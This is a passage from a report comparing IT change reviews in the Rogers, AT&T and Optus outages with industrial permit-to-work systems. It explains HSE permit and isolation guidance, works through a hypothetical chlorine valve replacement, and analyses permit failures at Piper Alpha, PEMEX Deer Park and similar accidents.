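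So the change went through without the closer review, and nobody had to break a rule. Rogers did have a lighter check, an audit of the settings in each change, but it failed to flag the deletion. The company also made several changes in the same overnight window, which helped mislead engineers about the cause. They took about 14 hours to find the right one. Rogers has since replaced the risk algorithm and added laboratory testing.

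On 22 February 2024, AT&T Mobility in the United States put a new network element into service with the wrong configuration, which caused the network to shut down all of the company's wireless connections. Broadband Breakfast's *February AT&T Outage Blocked 92 Million Calls FCC Says* (2024) reports that the outage blocked more than 92 million calls, including more than 25,000 to 911. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, published its findings on the outage in July 2024.

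Here the review was skipped. The FCC, quoted in Urgent Communications' *FCC report outlines cause of AT&T's February outage, impact on FirstNet*, says that the configuration did not conform to AT&T's own procedures, "which require peer review", and that as a result nobody detected the error before the element went live. Android Authority reproduces more of the FCC's list of causes, which includes weak controls to ensure that changes to the core network had approval. Those weak controls explain how the engineers could proceed without the required review.

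Tech.co's *The Real Reason Behind the AT&T Outage That Blocked 92M Calls* describes AT&T's peer review as "ineffective", which suggests that colleagues looked and missed the error. The FCC cited a "lack of peer review", which suggests that no review took place. Better reviewers, or better information for them, would address a missed error, but a skipped review calls for a hold point, a step that work may not pass until a named check has been made. AT&T chose a hold point, and maintenance can no longer go ahead without confirmation that the peer reviews are complete, according to Broadband Breakfast.

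A colleague would have been less certain to spot the mistake than the FCC's wording implies. AT&T did some laboratory testing, which missed it. The FCC thought that AT&T had either failed to reproduce live conditions or failed to test how the error would affect the wider network. Undoing the change took about two hours, but restoring service took at least 12, because phones trying to reconnect overwhelmed the systems that register them. A rollback plan that covered only the faulty element would have looked complete to a reviewer.

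Shortly after midnight on 18 September 2025, the Australian telecom company Optus and its contractor Nokia began a firewall upgrade in South Australia. For nearly 14 hours, customers across several states had trouble reaching Triple Zero, the emergency number. According to Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage*, about 75% of the more than 600 emergency calls made through the affected part of the network failed, and the outage has been linked to multiple deaths. Optus commissioned an independent review from Kerry Schott and released it that December.

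The engineers should have rerouted traffic before isolating the firewall. The review's list of ten mistakes, partly reproduced in Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), shows how they missed that step. Some engineers did not attend the project meetings meant to assess the impact of the work. The plan did not clearly include the rerouting, and Nokia's engineers then chose a written procedure that left it out. Three Nokia engineers reviewed that choice and Nokia approved it, according to RNZ's (2025) report on the review. Optus had also given Nokia incorrect instructions.

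Optus therefore had both kinds of lapse. Some of the people who should have assessed the impact skipped the meetings, and three reviewers later failed to notice that the method was wrong. To notice, a reviewer would have had to ask what traffic was passing through the firewall and where it would go once the firewall was off. Someone who checked only that the procedure was recognised and its steps were in order would have found nothing wrong.

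The classification probably made people less likely to ask that question. TelSoc, an Australian telecoms society, carries a report that Optus had planned the upgrade weeks ahead and assessed it as low risk. Ground News' *Australia's Optus September Outage Review Flags Urgent Protocol Gaps* adds that the ticket was labelled "no impact" and "urgent", and that Nokia used an outdated procedure from 2022. Ground News summarises other outlets' coverage, so these details are less certain than the rest. If they are right, "urgent" is a strange label for work planned weeks ahead.

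Optus, like Rogers, had a reassuring record. The Nightly's *Optus triple-0 failure* reports that engineers had completed 15 similar upgrades in the preceding months. By the same reasoning as before, a job that fails 18% of the time would still succeed 15 times in a row about one time in 20. The earlier upgrades may also have succeeded because somebody rerouted the traffic each time. If so, they were evidence for a different procedure from the one Nokia's reviewers approved.

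The checks after the change also missed the problem. Ordinary calls mostly continued to work. According to iTnews' *Optus firewall upgrade behind 13-hour Triple Zero outage*, the chief executive, Stephen Rue, said Optus's monitoring showed nothing abnormal afterwards, and that the company did not specifically monitor whether emergency calls were getting through.

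## How does a permit to work control a dangerous job?

The reviewers in the telecoms outages judged documents, whereas a permit to work also requires people to inspect the equipment. The permit is valid for only hours or days. The usual British reference is HSG250, which HSE published in 2005 for the petroleum, chemical and allied industries and still offers on its website. It describes how permits should work, not how plants actually use them.

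### Which jobs need a permit

HSE warns that issuing a permit "does not, by itself, make a job safe". Somebody still has to assess the risks, and the crew learns the results from the permit.

In HSG250, HSE considers permits most suitable for maintenance, repair, cleaning and other work outside normal production, for non-routine operations, and for jobs where several groups must coordinate or one group hands responsibility to another. For example, an operator who starts a pump every morning can follow a written procedure, but a mechanic who opens the same pump needs a permit because the mechanic's safety depends on the operators having emptied it and on nobody starting it.

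HSE advises against using permits for every job, since experience suggests that this weakens the whole system. Routine maintenance in a non-hazardous area doesn't normally need one. Suppose a supervisor starts a shift with 30 permits to issue, and each needs a ten-minute visit to the place of work, which adds up to five hours. If 20 of the permits are for jobs like painting an office corridor, dropping them cuts the visits to 100 minutes. If they are kept, the supervisor will probably sign some permits without a visit, perhaps including one for a dangerous job. HSE expects this kind of overload at the start of a shift, and recommends spreading the work out or providing more authorisers at busy times.

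### Who signs, and what the signature means

HSG250 calls the person who approves the work the issuing authority and the person who carries it out the performing authority, or permit holder. This report shortens these to "issuer" and "holder". The issuer normally works for the department that runs the plant, and the holder leads the crew that does the job.

The signatures below mostly follow the model form in HSG250. The site check comes from *Fabrication site construction safety recommended practice* (2018), by the International Association of Oil and Gas Producers (IOGP). Plants differ on whether the first two stages need separate signatures.

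| Stage | Who signs | What the signature asserts | Usual counterpart on a change ticket |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Request | Requester | This is the job, the place and the equipment | The request |
| Hazard assessment | Assessor, plus a senior authoriser for riskier jobs | The hazards and precautions listed fit this job | Risk rating |
| Isolation | Person who isolated the equipment | The listed valves and switches are secure and have passed their tests | None |
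| Site check | Holder | Someone has inspected the workplace, and it matches the permit | None |
| Issue | Issuer | Isolations and precautions are in place, except those possible only during the work; permission ends at a stated time | Approval, usually without an expiry |
| Acceptance | Holder | I understand the job, hazards and precautions, and have explained them to the crew | Rare |
| Restart after a suspension | Issuer | The plant is safe to work on again | None |
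| Extension or shift handover | Issuer and holder, including any new ones | The plant is still safe, newcomers know the hazards, and there is a new end time | None |
| Handback | Holder, then issuer | The work is complete; I agree, and the plant is ready for testing | None |
| Cancellation | Issuer | Tests are complete and the plant is back in service | Closing the ticket |

### Before the crew starts

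The requester describes the job and its limits, and an assessor then works out what could hurt someone. Next comes isolation, covered by a separate guide, HSE's *The safe isolation of plant and equipment* (2006), usually known as HSG253. Hall, in *Key aspects of HS(G) 253*, a set of slides by an HSE inspector, explains its three grades for pipework:

- Positive isolation separates the equipment completely. The crew removes a section of pipe or bolts a solid plate, called a spade, across the pipe behind closed valves.
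- Proved isolation relies on closed valves with a bleed, a small outlet through which the operator can check whether they hold.
- Non-proved isolation relies on one or two closed valves with no means of checking them.

A valve can look closed and still leak. According to HSE's answers in *HSE webinar follow-up* (2026), published in the health and safety magazine HSM, a firm must test any valve it uses in an isolation. An extra valve that nobody can test may still hold back some of the contents, but it doesn't count as proven.

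A change ticket usually has no equivalent to this physical proof. The closest thing in the firewall example was the executor's check of the live rules, which came after the approval. A permit's issuer needs the proof before signing.

The site check is also missing from most tickets. AIGA's *Work Permit Systems*, from the Asian industrial gases association, has staff isolate the equipment first. The issuer and the person receiving the permit then meet at the job site before completing the form, so they can compare what they write with the equipment in front of them. CCPS's *Common Elements*, from an American body for chemical process safety, reproduces a recommendation made after two contract workers died of nitrogen asphyxiation near an opening in a reactor. It calls for the requester and a unit operator to visit the site for all proposed work, to identify special precautions and the status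 of the equipment.

A joint visit might have helped at the Ciniza refinery, where one mechanic noticed the valve's indicator but told nobody. Inspecting the valve with the operator would have given him an obvious moment to mention it. HSE says someone from the site should also show a visiting technician that there is no leakage or pressure inside the isolated section before anyone opens it. It also encourages technicians to challenge an isolation that looks inadequate and ask to see the documents.

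The issuer then signs and the holder accepts. Acceptance makes the holder responsible for briefing the crew, so a holder who signs at the control-room desk and sends the crew to work without briefing them has signed a false statement. IOGP also rules out changes to a permit in the field. If the crew finds that the job requires more than the permit allows, the holder must resubmit the permit for full approval.

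### While the permit is live

HSE recommends displaying one copy of the permit at or near the place of work and another in the control room. The crew and passers-by can read the site copy to see what the permit allows. Operators can see from the control room copy not to open a valve that the crew needs closed.

A permit expires at a stated time, whether or not the crew has finished, which forces someone to check the plant again. The new check matters because conditions can change during a job. A valve that held at nine may leak by five, or another crew may have started work next door. An extension should therefore require a new check, not just a new time on the form. The time window on an IT change ticket, by contrast, is mainly there to let other people know when to expect the work.

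If a job runs into the next shift, the incoming issuer and holder need to know what the first crew has taken apart and what state the plant is in. The outgoing people may be the only ones who know most of this. HSG250 includes the handover in the permit system, and the new issuer and holder sign before work continues.

Suspending a permit stops the work without ending the job. HSE's examples of reasons to suspend include a general alarm, a wait for spare parts, a conflict with another job and a change in the scope of the work. The suspended permit stays in the records, along with the condition in which the crew left the plant, and nobody resumes work until the issuer has confirmed that it is safe. This keeps a half-open pipe from being forgotten while no one is working on it. When an isolation stays in place for a long time, HSE expects staff to monitor the isolated section for a build-up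 of pressure, at intervals set by a risk assessment.

### Giving the equipment back

Handback is the formal return of equipment to its operators. The permit holder certifies that the work is complete, and the issuer agrees, certifies that the plant is ready for testing and takes back control. Webb (2022) adds in *Safe plant reinstatement following intrusive work; new Energy Institute guidance* that the issuer's check should always include a site visit. Cancellation of the permit follows once the equipment has passed its tests and is running again.

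Under a permit to work, handback requires agreement from a second person, who will have to use the equipment afterwards. In IT, the person who makes a change often tests it and closes the ticket alone.

Some evidence suggests that this stage is worth the effort. British offshore operators reported 5,187 accidental releases of oil or gas between October 1992 and the end of 2020, and Webb counts 811 of them, or 15.6%, during reinstatement or start-up. Between 2016 and 2020 the share was 7.2% (38 of 531). Webb argues that the risk is still high because plants spend so little time in these phases. The figures cover every kind of failure during a restart, though, so they don't show how many releases a better handback would have prevented.

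Steps taken to make a job safe can themselves need undoing afterwards. Webb describes a release of 97 kg of gas after a crew had used a bleed valve to confirm that a line was isolated. When gas returned to the line, the valve was still open and its cover was not fully tightened. The permit did not mention the bleed valve, so anyone relying on the permit alone at handback would have missed it.

### Special permits and shared isolations

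HSG250 distinguishes several kinds of permit and supporting certificate, because different jobs can kill in different ways.

Hot work is any job that could ignite something, such as welding or grinding. Its permit usually requires a test for flammable gas and a person to watch for fire, often for some time after the work ends. Confined space entry means going into a tank, vessel or similar enclosure, where the air may be poisonous or short of oxygen. The permit covers air tests, an attendant outside and a way to rescue people. CCPS's *Confined Space Entry* also calls for every member of the work party to sign on to the permit, to provide a list of who may be inside. Breaking containment means opening a pipe or vessel that has held a hazardous substance, and its permit mostly covers isolation and what might remain inside.

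One job can need more than one type of permit. Unbolting a valve from a pipe breaks containment, while cutting out a welded valve breaks containment and is also hot work. HSE lists using the wrong type of permit among the ways major hazards arise. If a fitter starts cutting under a permit for unbolting, the pipe may be well isolated without anyone having tested for gas.

Two permits can also depend on the same closed valve. Suppose one crew is repairing a pump while another calibrates a gauge on the same line. The gauge crew finishes first and asks the operator to unlock and open the valve, which would send the contents of the line towards the open pump. To prevent this, Webb recommends cross-references between the permits and an isolation certificate that lists every permit relying on the closed valve. The operator can then unlock it only when every job on the list has ended. A change schedule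 similarly helps prevent clashes in time, but it doesn't usually record that one team's safety depends on another team's setting staying unchanged.

### Replacing a valve on a chlorine line

In a hypothetical chemical plant, a pipe 100 mm wide carries chlorine, a toxic gas, to a reactor at 3 bar above atmospheric pressure. A valve in the pipe, V3, has begun to leak and needs replacing. Valves V1 and V2, with a bleed between them, can shut off the supply. V4 and V5, also with a bleed between them, can stop gas coming back from the reactor. A non-return valve between V3 and V4 lets gas through in one direction only.

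The assessor first chooses the grade of isolation, using the selection tool from HSG253 as Hall sets it out. Chlorine is toxic, so it belongs in category 1. The release factor is low because the pipe is between 5 and 20 cm wide and at under 10 bar. The location factor is high because a cloud of chlorine could drift beyond the fence, and Hall rates a similar toxic-gas line as high for the same reason. Low release and high location give outcome B, which requires positive isolation in category 1. If the assessor had thought only of the two fitters at the pipe and rated the location as low, the result would have been outcome C, which also requires positive isolation in category 1. That mistake would have mattered with a flammable gas in the same pipe, because in category 2 outcome B requires positive isolation but outcome C requires only proved isolation.

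Positive isolation means a spade on each side of V3. But bolting in a spade requires opening the pipe, which is the job the spade is meant to make safe. Replacing V3 alone opens two joints. With spades, the fitters open two more joints twice each, to insert the plates and later remove them, which makes six openings. HSE accepts that closed valves, proven to hold, may be enough for work lasting less than about 24 hours if a risk assessment supports it. It adds that this may not suit very toxic substances, so the plant in this example uses spades.

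Before anyone fits them, an operator proves each valve separately, starting on the supply side:

1. Close V4 and V5, then close V2 while the supply is still pressing against it. Vent the pipe beyond V2 to a scrubber, a unit that neutralises chlorine, and watch the pressure there. A rise means that V2 leaks.
2. Close V1, vent the space between V1 and V2 through the bleed, shut the bleed and watch again. A rise means that V1 leaks.

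The operator then proves V4 and V5 from the reactor side in the same way. HSE says HSG253 gives no acceptable leak rate, so the plant must decide in advance how large a rise counts as a failure. After purging the pipe with nitrogen, the fitters wear breathing apparatus to insert the spades under a separate permit. The permit for replacing V3 looks like this.

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Number and type | 0417, breaking containment |
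| Place and equipment | Chlorine building, ground floor, valve V3 (tag checked at the valve) |
| Job and limits | Unbolt V3 and fit a new valve of the same type; no cutting, welding or grinding |
| Hazards | Chlorine trapped in the body of V3 or beyond the non-return valve; nitrogen from purging; lifting a heavy valve |
| Isolation | Certificate 088: V1, V2, V4 and V5 closed, tested and locked; both bleeds checked; spades fitted on both sides |
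| Precautions | Half-open V3 during purging to clear its body; vent on both sides of the non-return valve; test the air before and during the work |
| Protective equipment | Air-fed breathing apparatus, chemical suit and gloves |
| Emergency | Leave upwind, raise the alarm; rescuer with breathing apparatus standing by |
| Related permits | 0412, calibrating a pressure gauge on the same line, also under certificate 088 |
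| Valid | 14 May, 09:30 to 17:30 |
| Issue | Shift supervisor, 09:20, after visiting the valve with the lead fitter |
| Acceptance | Lead fitter, 09:25, after briefing the crew |
| Extension | Not used |
| Handback | Lead fitter, 16:10: new valve fitted, tools removed. Shift supervisor, 16:35: checked at the valve, ready for testing |
| Cancellation | Shift supervisor, 15 May, 11:20: leak test passed, line back in service |

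The hazards row requires the most knowledge of this particular pipe. A ball valve can hold gas in its body when it is fully open or fully closed, so even a crew that purged the pipe perfectly could release some gas while lifting V3 out. If the crew vented only the supply side of the non-return valve, a gauge there would read zero while gas remained on the other side.

The plant removes the spades before it tests the line for leaks, because removing them disturbs two joints again and an earlier test would not cover those joints. The test uses nitrogen, and Webb gives 90% to 95% of the pressure at which the relief valve opens as typical, with soap solution on the joints so that leaks show as bubbles. The operator removes the locks only after this test, and only if the gauge crew has finished too.

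### What an electronic system changes

HSE's experience suggests that most offshore operators now use electronic systems for this. HSE says these systems can give an overview of the isolations in place and the valves under lock. A program can also find a cross-reference, such as the one between permits 0412 and 0417, more easily than a supervisor with a rack of paper forms can.

Software can also enforce the order of the steps. *What is permit to work software*, from Wolters Kluwer, which sells such systems, describes a permit that cannot go live until the risk assessment is complete and the isolation is in place, and cannot close until somebody has removed the isolation. The first rule is a useful hold point, though the program usually relies on someone's record that V1 is closed. If the Ciniza refinery had used such software, its operator could still have recorded the open valve as closed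 in good faith. The second rule needs care when jobs share an isolation, because applied literally it would keep the gauge crew's permit open until the valve crew had also finished, which is safe but makes the list of live permits less accurate.

HSG250 advises operators to check, before they rely on electronic permits, that the system prevents unauthorised people from signing, tells everyone concerned about changes to a permit already issued, prints copies for the place of work and has a backup if it fails. HSE also wants to rule out issuing a permit remotely without a site visit. A supervisor with a laptop can approve many jobs from a desk, a temptation that barely exists with a paper form at the plant.

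Copying is another risk. HSE's *Offshore process isolation failures present major accident hazard risk* (2025) reports from inspections that electronic systems encourage "copy and paste", which can fail to reflect the hazards of the task at hand. It also found that risk assessments frequently missed trapped fluids, pressure sources and non-return valves. In the chlorine example, suppose the plant had added the non-return valve after V3 was last replaced. An assessor who reused the old permit would have a complete form that left out the gas trapped behind the new valve. A field that requires a fresh reading, such as that day's pressure on each side of the non-return valve, would be harder to fill in by copying.

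## Where do permits to work fail, and how well do they work?

Accident investigations show in detail how permits fail, but they give little idea of how often permits fail or how many accidents they prevent. In the two cases described most fully here, the crews had permits, and the trouble began when one group had to pass on what it knew about the plant to another.

### Piper Alpha

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, operated by the American company Occidental. Explosions struck it late on 6 July 1988, and most of its upper structure collapsed into the sea over the next few hours. According to *Piper Alpha* (Macleod and Richardson, 2018), 167 men died and losses came to about £2 billion. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry. The exact cause remains uncertain, according to the British safety magazine SHP, so the events below are the sequence Cullen thought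 likely.

The platform had two pumps, A and B, for condensate, a flammable liquid that forms from natural gas. On the day shift, a crew isolated pump A for two jobs, each with its own permit. One was a general overhaul, which nobody had started, and the other was a test of the pump's relief valve, which opens if the pressure gets too high. According to Loss Prevention Bulletin (2018), a crane lifted the valve out for recertification in the workshop, and the job required the crew to fix blind flanges, which are solid metal discs, securely over the open pipe. The valve's position was one module above the pump, out of sight of anyone standing beside the pump. According to Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha*, the fitters probably tightened the bolts only by hand because they expected to put the valve back the same day.

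At the end of the shift, the Piper Alpha maintenance crew had no crane to lift the safety valve. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Piper Alpha case history* says they decided against overtime. The supervisor suspended the permit and returned it to the control room without telling the operators how the job stood. Human Factors 101 says the operators were deep in conversation and he left the form there.

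Later that evening pump B stopped, and the night crew started pump A. Gas leaked from where the valve had been and ignited. According to the Press and Journal's *Piper Alpha Cullen report left no stone unturned*, Cullen concluded that shortcomings in the shift handover and in how people carried out the permit system had left the operators unaware that the valve was missing.

Each permit made sense on its own. Someone who found only the overhaul permit would have learned that pump A was out of use but that nobody had yet worked on it, and could reasonably have concluded that it was safe to reconnect. The other permit covered the hole in the pipework. If each permit had named the other, as Webb recommends for jobs that share an isolation, that person would have had a reason to look for the second one.

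The suspension also restrained the wrong people. The usual rule, stated in *Lead process safety metrics* from Britain's Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), is that nobody works under a suspended permit until someone reissues it. That stops the fitters from carrying on, but on Piper Alpha the fitters had gone off shift, and the danger came from operators who wanted to run the pump, not work on it. To stop them, the pump's controls also need a safeguard when a permit is suspended, such as a lock that stays on until the valve is back in place.

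The written system seems to have been better than the practice. According to an anonymous account reposted on the blog moonmetrix, a weaker source than the others, Occidental's procedure required maintenance and operations staff to meet, inspect the site and sign off permits together. But the operators were busy with their own handover at that hour, so maintenance staff got used to signing the forms and leaving them in the control room or the safety office. The lead operators did not discuss suspended permits when they changed shifts. This fits the other accounts of that evening.

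Such a habit can form when the timetable makes the rule hard to follow. Suppose eight crews finish at six o'clock and a joint inspection takes ten minutes. One operator would need 80 minutes for all eight, just when the next shift is waiting for a briefing. Crews would have had to wait every evening unless people broke the rule or changed the timetable. Ending the maintenance shift an hour or two before the operators' shift would have removed much of the conflict at little cost.

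Occidental's managers did not notice the gap. Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reported Cullen's finding that the company was too easily satisfied with its permit system because it took the absence of reported problems as a sign that all was well. That absence is very weak evidence. If a platform suspended one permit a day and mishandled every one, with a 1 in 10,000 chance each time that somebody would start the equipment and cause a disaster, it would still have an 83% chance of getting through five years without one. Checking the filed forms might also have reassured managers, since the fitters did sign them. The surest way to find the fault was to watch the shift change in the control room.

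Failures in the permit system explain the leak better than they explain the death toll. AIChE says that 81 people died of smoke inhalation in the crew quarters while waiting for instructions that never came. A better handover might have prevented the fire, but once it started, their survival depended on the evacuation.

### Deer Park

On 10 October 2024 two contract workers at the PEMEX refinery in Deer Park, Texas, unbolted the wrong pipe, releasing more than 27,000 pounds of hydrogen sulfide, a gas that can kill almost instantly at high concentrations. One of them died, as did a man from another company who was working about 250 feet downwind. Almost everything below about the accident comes from the Chemical Safety Board's (CSB) final report, *Fatal Hydrogen Sulfide Release at PEMEX Deer Park Refinery* (2026).

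The refinery's Amine Unit had two identical sets of equipment, ARU6 and ARU7, which shared platforms. ARU6 was shut down, empty and isolated for maintenance, while ARU7 was running. A night crew had fitted 15 blinds in the ARU6 pipes. A blind does the same job as the spade in the chlorine example, and some types stay in the pipe and rotate between an open and a closed position. Operators hung numbered tags directly on 14 of the blinds. The last, Blind 407, was hard to reach, so they hung its tag on a railing above it.

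At 8:18 on the morning of the accident, an operator issued one permit to remove all 15 blinds. He walked the foreman and the four boilermakers who would do the work through the unit and showed them that the pipes at the first 13 blinds were empty. He did not do this for the last two, which were on pipes for acid gas, about 90% hydrogen sulfide, because he expected to be present when the crew opened them. He watched 12 of the first 13 come out and then left for other duties. At about 3:30 p.m. he briefed his replacement and went home. Less than an hour later, two of the boilermakers stood on a platform about 25 feet up, facing two identical pipes five feet apart, with no operator present.

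Several clues could have told them which pipe was which.

| Clue | What the two men faced |
| --- | --- |
| Numbered tag for Blind 407 | On the railing above, where they did not see it |
| Drawing and list of blinds | A rough sketch that put Blind 407 beside Blind 408, which was several yards away on another pipe |
| Circle and cross drawn on the flange | On the correct flange, left over from the night crew's work; nobody had to erase such marks |
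| Pipe labels | None, although the refinery's own policy required them |
| Position of the blinds | The one on ARU7 was visibly open, a sign that the pipe was in use, but they were not checking for this |
| Lock on the isolated valve | On ARU6, but from the platform that valve seemed to line up with the ARU7 pipe |
| Red flange-locking device | On ARU7, the running pipe |

They relied on the last clue. They had been working in the Sulfur Unit next door for at least ten days, and such devices were on blinds there, so they had learned to look for them. Everything in that unit was empty, and the boilermakers believed that the Amine Unit was part of the same shutdown. The foreman knew it was not, but his crew never learned this, and the refinery had no step for checking whether the crew understood the hazards.

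The permit did require a check at the dangerous moment. It included the words "Ops present for each break", meaning an operator had to be there whenever the crew first opened connected piping. The operator told investigators that he had also asked the foreman to alert someone before the acid gas work. The foreman thought the requirement covered only the first break of the morning and that he had verbal permission for the rest. The requirement didn't name anyone or include a space for a signature, so the crew could miss it and keep working. The CSB concluded that the permit lacked a defined hold point.

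Under the refinery's rules, the last two blinds should have had a separate permit. The rules allowed several jobs on one permit only if the isolation, hazards and safeguards were the same, and the last two blinds required a supplied-air respirator while the first 13 did not. The CSB argues that a separate permit, issued just before the acid gas work, would have led to another site inspection and probably prevented the accident. We find this convincing because a crew with a vague permit can forget to find an operator, but a crew with no permit has to find one to get it.

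The single permit also made poor use of the operator's time. The first 13 blinds took until about three in the afternoon, and staying for every break, including the last two, would have taken his whole shift. He watched 12 of the safer jobs, and nobody watched the dangerous ones. The same problem led HSE to advise against permits for every minor job, but here it arose within one permit. A rule that required an operator only at the two acid gas blinds would have been much easier to follow.

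A joint site visit might have helped at Ciniza, but one did not prevent the release at Deer Park. The crew there had walked the unit with the operator that morning, about eight hours earlier. The CSB quotes the safety engineer Trevor Kletz's warning that workers can open the wrong item even after someone has taken them to the right one. The refinery already had a stronger procedure for cutting pipes, but it did not cover unbolting. Under that procedure, the workers put orange tape where they understood the cut should go, and they and an operator signed the tape during the site inspection, before anyone issued the permit. Since the accident, the refinery has required an operator to hang the tag directly on the blind, and both the equipment owner and the worker who will open the flange must sign it. Any worker who takes over must sign it too.

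Someone had ticked the permit's box for conflicting work, but nobody had filled in the form that should have gone with it. The Amine Unit's own maintenance procedure warned that a large leak could drift into neighboring units, and dozens of contractors were working downwind in the Sulfur Unit. One operator told the CSB, "That box probably gets checked a lot without people even thinking about it". Neither the form nor the procedures explained how to judge a conflict, so even a careful operator would have had to invent a method. If someone had assessed the conflict, the refinery might have postponed the job until fewer people were downwind.

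Managers could have found these habits through permit audits. PEMEX Deer Park had set up the audits after finding that completed permits did not match its procedures, but it did not keep them up, and operators went on issuing permits without input from their supervisors. Occidental, by contrast, had taken the absence of reported problems as a sign that all was well.

### Paperwork that does not match the pipe

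The CSB says that workers regularly open the wrong equipment, and describes two more cases from 2025. At the PBF Energy refinery in Martinez, California, contractors who did not know the site's tagging practice unbolted the wrong flange on 1 February. At an Olin plant in Freeport, Texas, on 20 May, operators had isolated and tagged one rupture disc (a thin plate that bursts to relieve pressure), but the permit covered its twin.

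| Site | Equipment on the permit | Equipment that operators had emptied | Equipment that the crew opened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deer Park | Blind 407 on ARU6 | ARU6 | The matching flange on ARU7 |
| Martinez | Flange A | Pipe section for the job at Flange A | Flange B, on the live process |
| Freeport | Disc RD-217N | Disc RD-217S | Disc RD-217N |

At Freeport, the planning documents correctly identified the disc that needed replacing, but the operators emptied the wrong pipe. The mechanics followed the permit and opened a pipe that had not been emptied. About 8,000 pounds of chlorine escaped, and one employee was seriously injured. If the mechanics had followed the tag instead, they would have opened an empty pipe and replaced the wrong disc, which would have been a nuisance. Neither the operator nor the mechanics had walked to the site to confirm the location, and the mechanics had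 not reviewed or signed the tag or the isolation plan. Even when the permit is correct and the isolation is sound, the job can be deadly if they concern different pipes, so workers have to compare the two at the equipment, with the permit in hand.

The fire in the Martinez case lasted three days. The crew started to unbolt the flange at about 1:25 p.m., and by about 1:30 the escaping liquid, some of it hotter than 600 degrees Fahrenheit, had ignited. A fire like this can start without welding or grinding. Plants usually deal with fire through the hot-work permit, which covers sparks that the crew brings to the job. A permit to open a pipe has to deal with fire as well, since the pipe may supply the fuel and something nearby may supply the spark. HSE's *The fires and explosion at BP Oil Grangemouth Refinery Ltd* describes a 1987 fire during maintenance of a flare system, the pipework that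 takes waste gas to be burned. Flammable liquid that nobody expected, "although foreseeably" present, escaped and killed two men. The investigators found that the company had not rigorously excluded sources of ignition, and they criticised the means of escape and the permit procedures.

### The rush at the start of a shift

H2Tools, a website on hydrogen safety, describes a large plant that had the start-of-shift overload HSE warns about. On-duty operators originally issued the permits, and the requests at the start of the day shift would overwhelm the operator at the control board and completely distract him from running the equipment. The company therefore appointed approvers specially for this "rush hour".

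This follows HSE's suggestion of more authorisers at busy times, but it may have had a downside, because H2Tools' summary of the case lists a "failure to consider safety in the change process". One likely problem is that the operator at the board knows which pumps are running and what broke overnight, while an approver who comes in for two hours has to ask. If the approver doesn't ask, the queue gets shorter because the check is worse. HSE's other suggestion, to spread the work across the day, avoids this because a job that can wait until ten o'clock gets an approver who has time to visit it.

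Delay also tempts people to work without a permit. In one case HSE cites, an employee knowingly bypassed the permit system to help an operator. Nobody assessed the breathing line, and the operator inhaled nitrogen instead of air. HSE does not attribute this to delay, but someone trying to help is more likely to bypass the system when a permit takes an hour.

### What accident reports leave out

These cases are good evidence of how permits can fail, but the way they come to be written up makes them a poor guide to how well permits work.

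The CSB investigates accidental releases that kill or seriously injure someone or cause substantial property damage. It therefore sees a crew that opens the wrong flange on a full pipe, but not one that does so on an empty pipe, or one that an operator stops in time. If crews across the industry went to the wrong equipment 200 times in a year, and permit checks stopped 190 of those mistakes while the other ten ended in accidents, the catch rate would be 95%. If there were only 11 such mistakes and the checks stopped one, the catch rate would be 9%, but investigators would see the same ten accidents.

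A fault that turns up in every accident report may also be common in jobs that go well. If 60% of all permits contained a vague line like the one at Deer Park, the permits for three unrelated accidents would all contain one about 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), even if such lines did no harm. To show that vague lines matter, an investigator would have to examine permits from comparable jobs that ended safely and find that fewer of those permits contain one.

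Without that comparison, the argument has to rest on tracing what happened step by step, which can be strong evidence. Deer Park even offers a small comparison, since the same crew, with the same permit on the same day, opened 13 flanges without a release. Blind 407 was different because its tag hung elsewhere, an identical live pipe stood beside it, and a stray locking device marked the wrong pipe. So the permit's wide scope cannot have caused the mistake by itself, but it mattered because it left the crew alone at the one place where the markings misled them.

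HSE's guidance for assessors lists nine ways in which permits can lead to a major hazard, including wrong information on the form, unauthorised staff in permit roles, unsafe handover and too little monitoring. Piper Alpha and Deer Park match several of them. HSE does not rank them or estimate how common they are. It also calls failures during isolation and restart one of the main causes of leaks, and Webb gives offshore figures for restart. This evidence covers the share of leaks that came from such work, but not how many such jobs ended safely or how many would have gone wrong without a permit.

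### Why nobody has run a trial like the surgical ones

We know of no trial of permits comparable to those of surgical checklists. The first obstacle is that disasters are rare. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, a common rule of thumb is that a trial needs about 16 × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*² cases in each of two groups, where *p* is the average failure rate and *d* is the difference in rates. If 10% of surgical patients had a complication and a checklist cut this to 5%, about 450 patients in each group would be enough. If one permitted job in 10,000 ended in a serious release and a better permit halved that rate, each group would need about 480,000 jobs. A plant that issues 30 permits a day would take about 44 years to fill one group.

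The real requirement would be even higher. Crews in the same plant share operators, valves and habits, so researchers would have to assign whole plants to one version or the other, and plants differ in age, products and management. The trial also couldn't include a group without permits, because no responsible company would open chlorine lines without them, so it could only compare one kind of permit with another.

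As evidence for the narrower claim that marking the right spot prevents mistakes, the CSB cites hospital figures and the American "call before you dig" number, 811, which gets utility companies to mark buried pipes and cables before anyone excavates. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, diggers who call first have a 99% chance of avoiding an incident. We can't tell from this how much calling helps without the figure for those who don't call. Calling halves the risk if 98% of them also avoid an incident, and achieves nothing if 99% do. The case for marking pipes still seems strong to us, mostly because the signed tag addresses the exact mistake that these crews made.

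Audits are more practical than trials, provided that the auditor visits the job. Reading completed forms measures only recorded compliance, and both the ticked box at Deer Park and the signed permit on Piper Alpha would have passed. An auditor at a live job can compare the tag, the valve and the permit, and ask the crew which nearby pipes are in use. At Deer Park, that question would have exposed the boilermakers' mistaken belief. If an auditor visits 60 randomly chosen jobs and finds no faulty isolation, the true share of jobs with one is probably below 5%. Showing that the share is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 visits, which is still far less work than a trial.

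The same method would allow a fair comparison of paper and electronic permits. A company could audit 300 jobs before it changes systems and 300 a few months afterwards, using the same questions, and keep some units on paper in the meantime to control for other changes. It should count errors found at the equipment and ignore missing signatures, because software would almost certainly reduce those whether or not anyone had checked the equipment.

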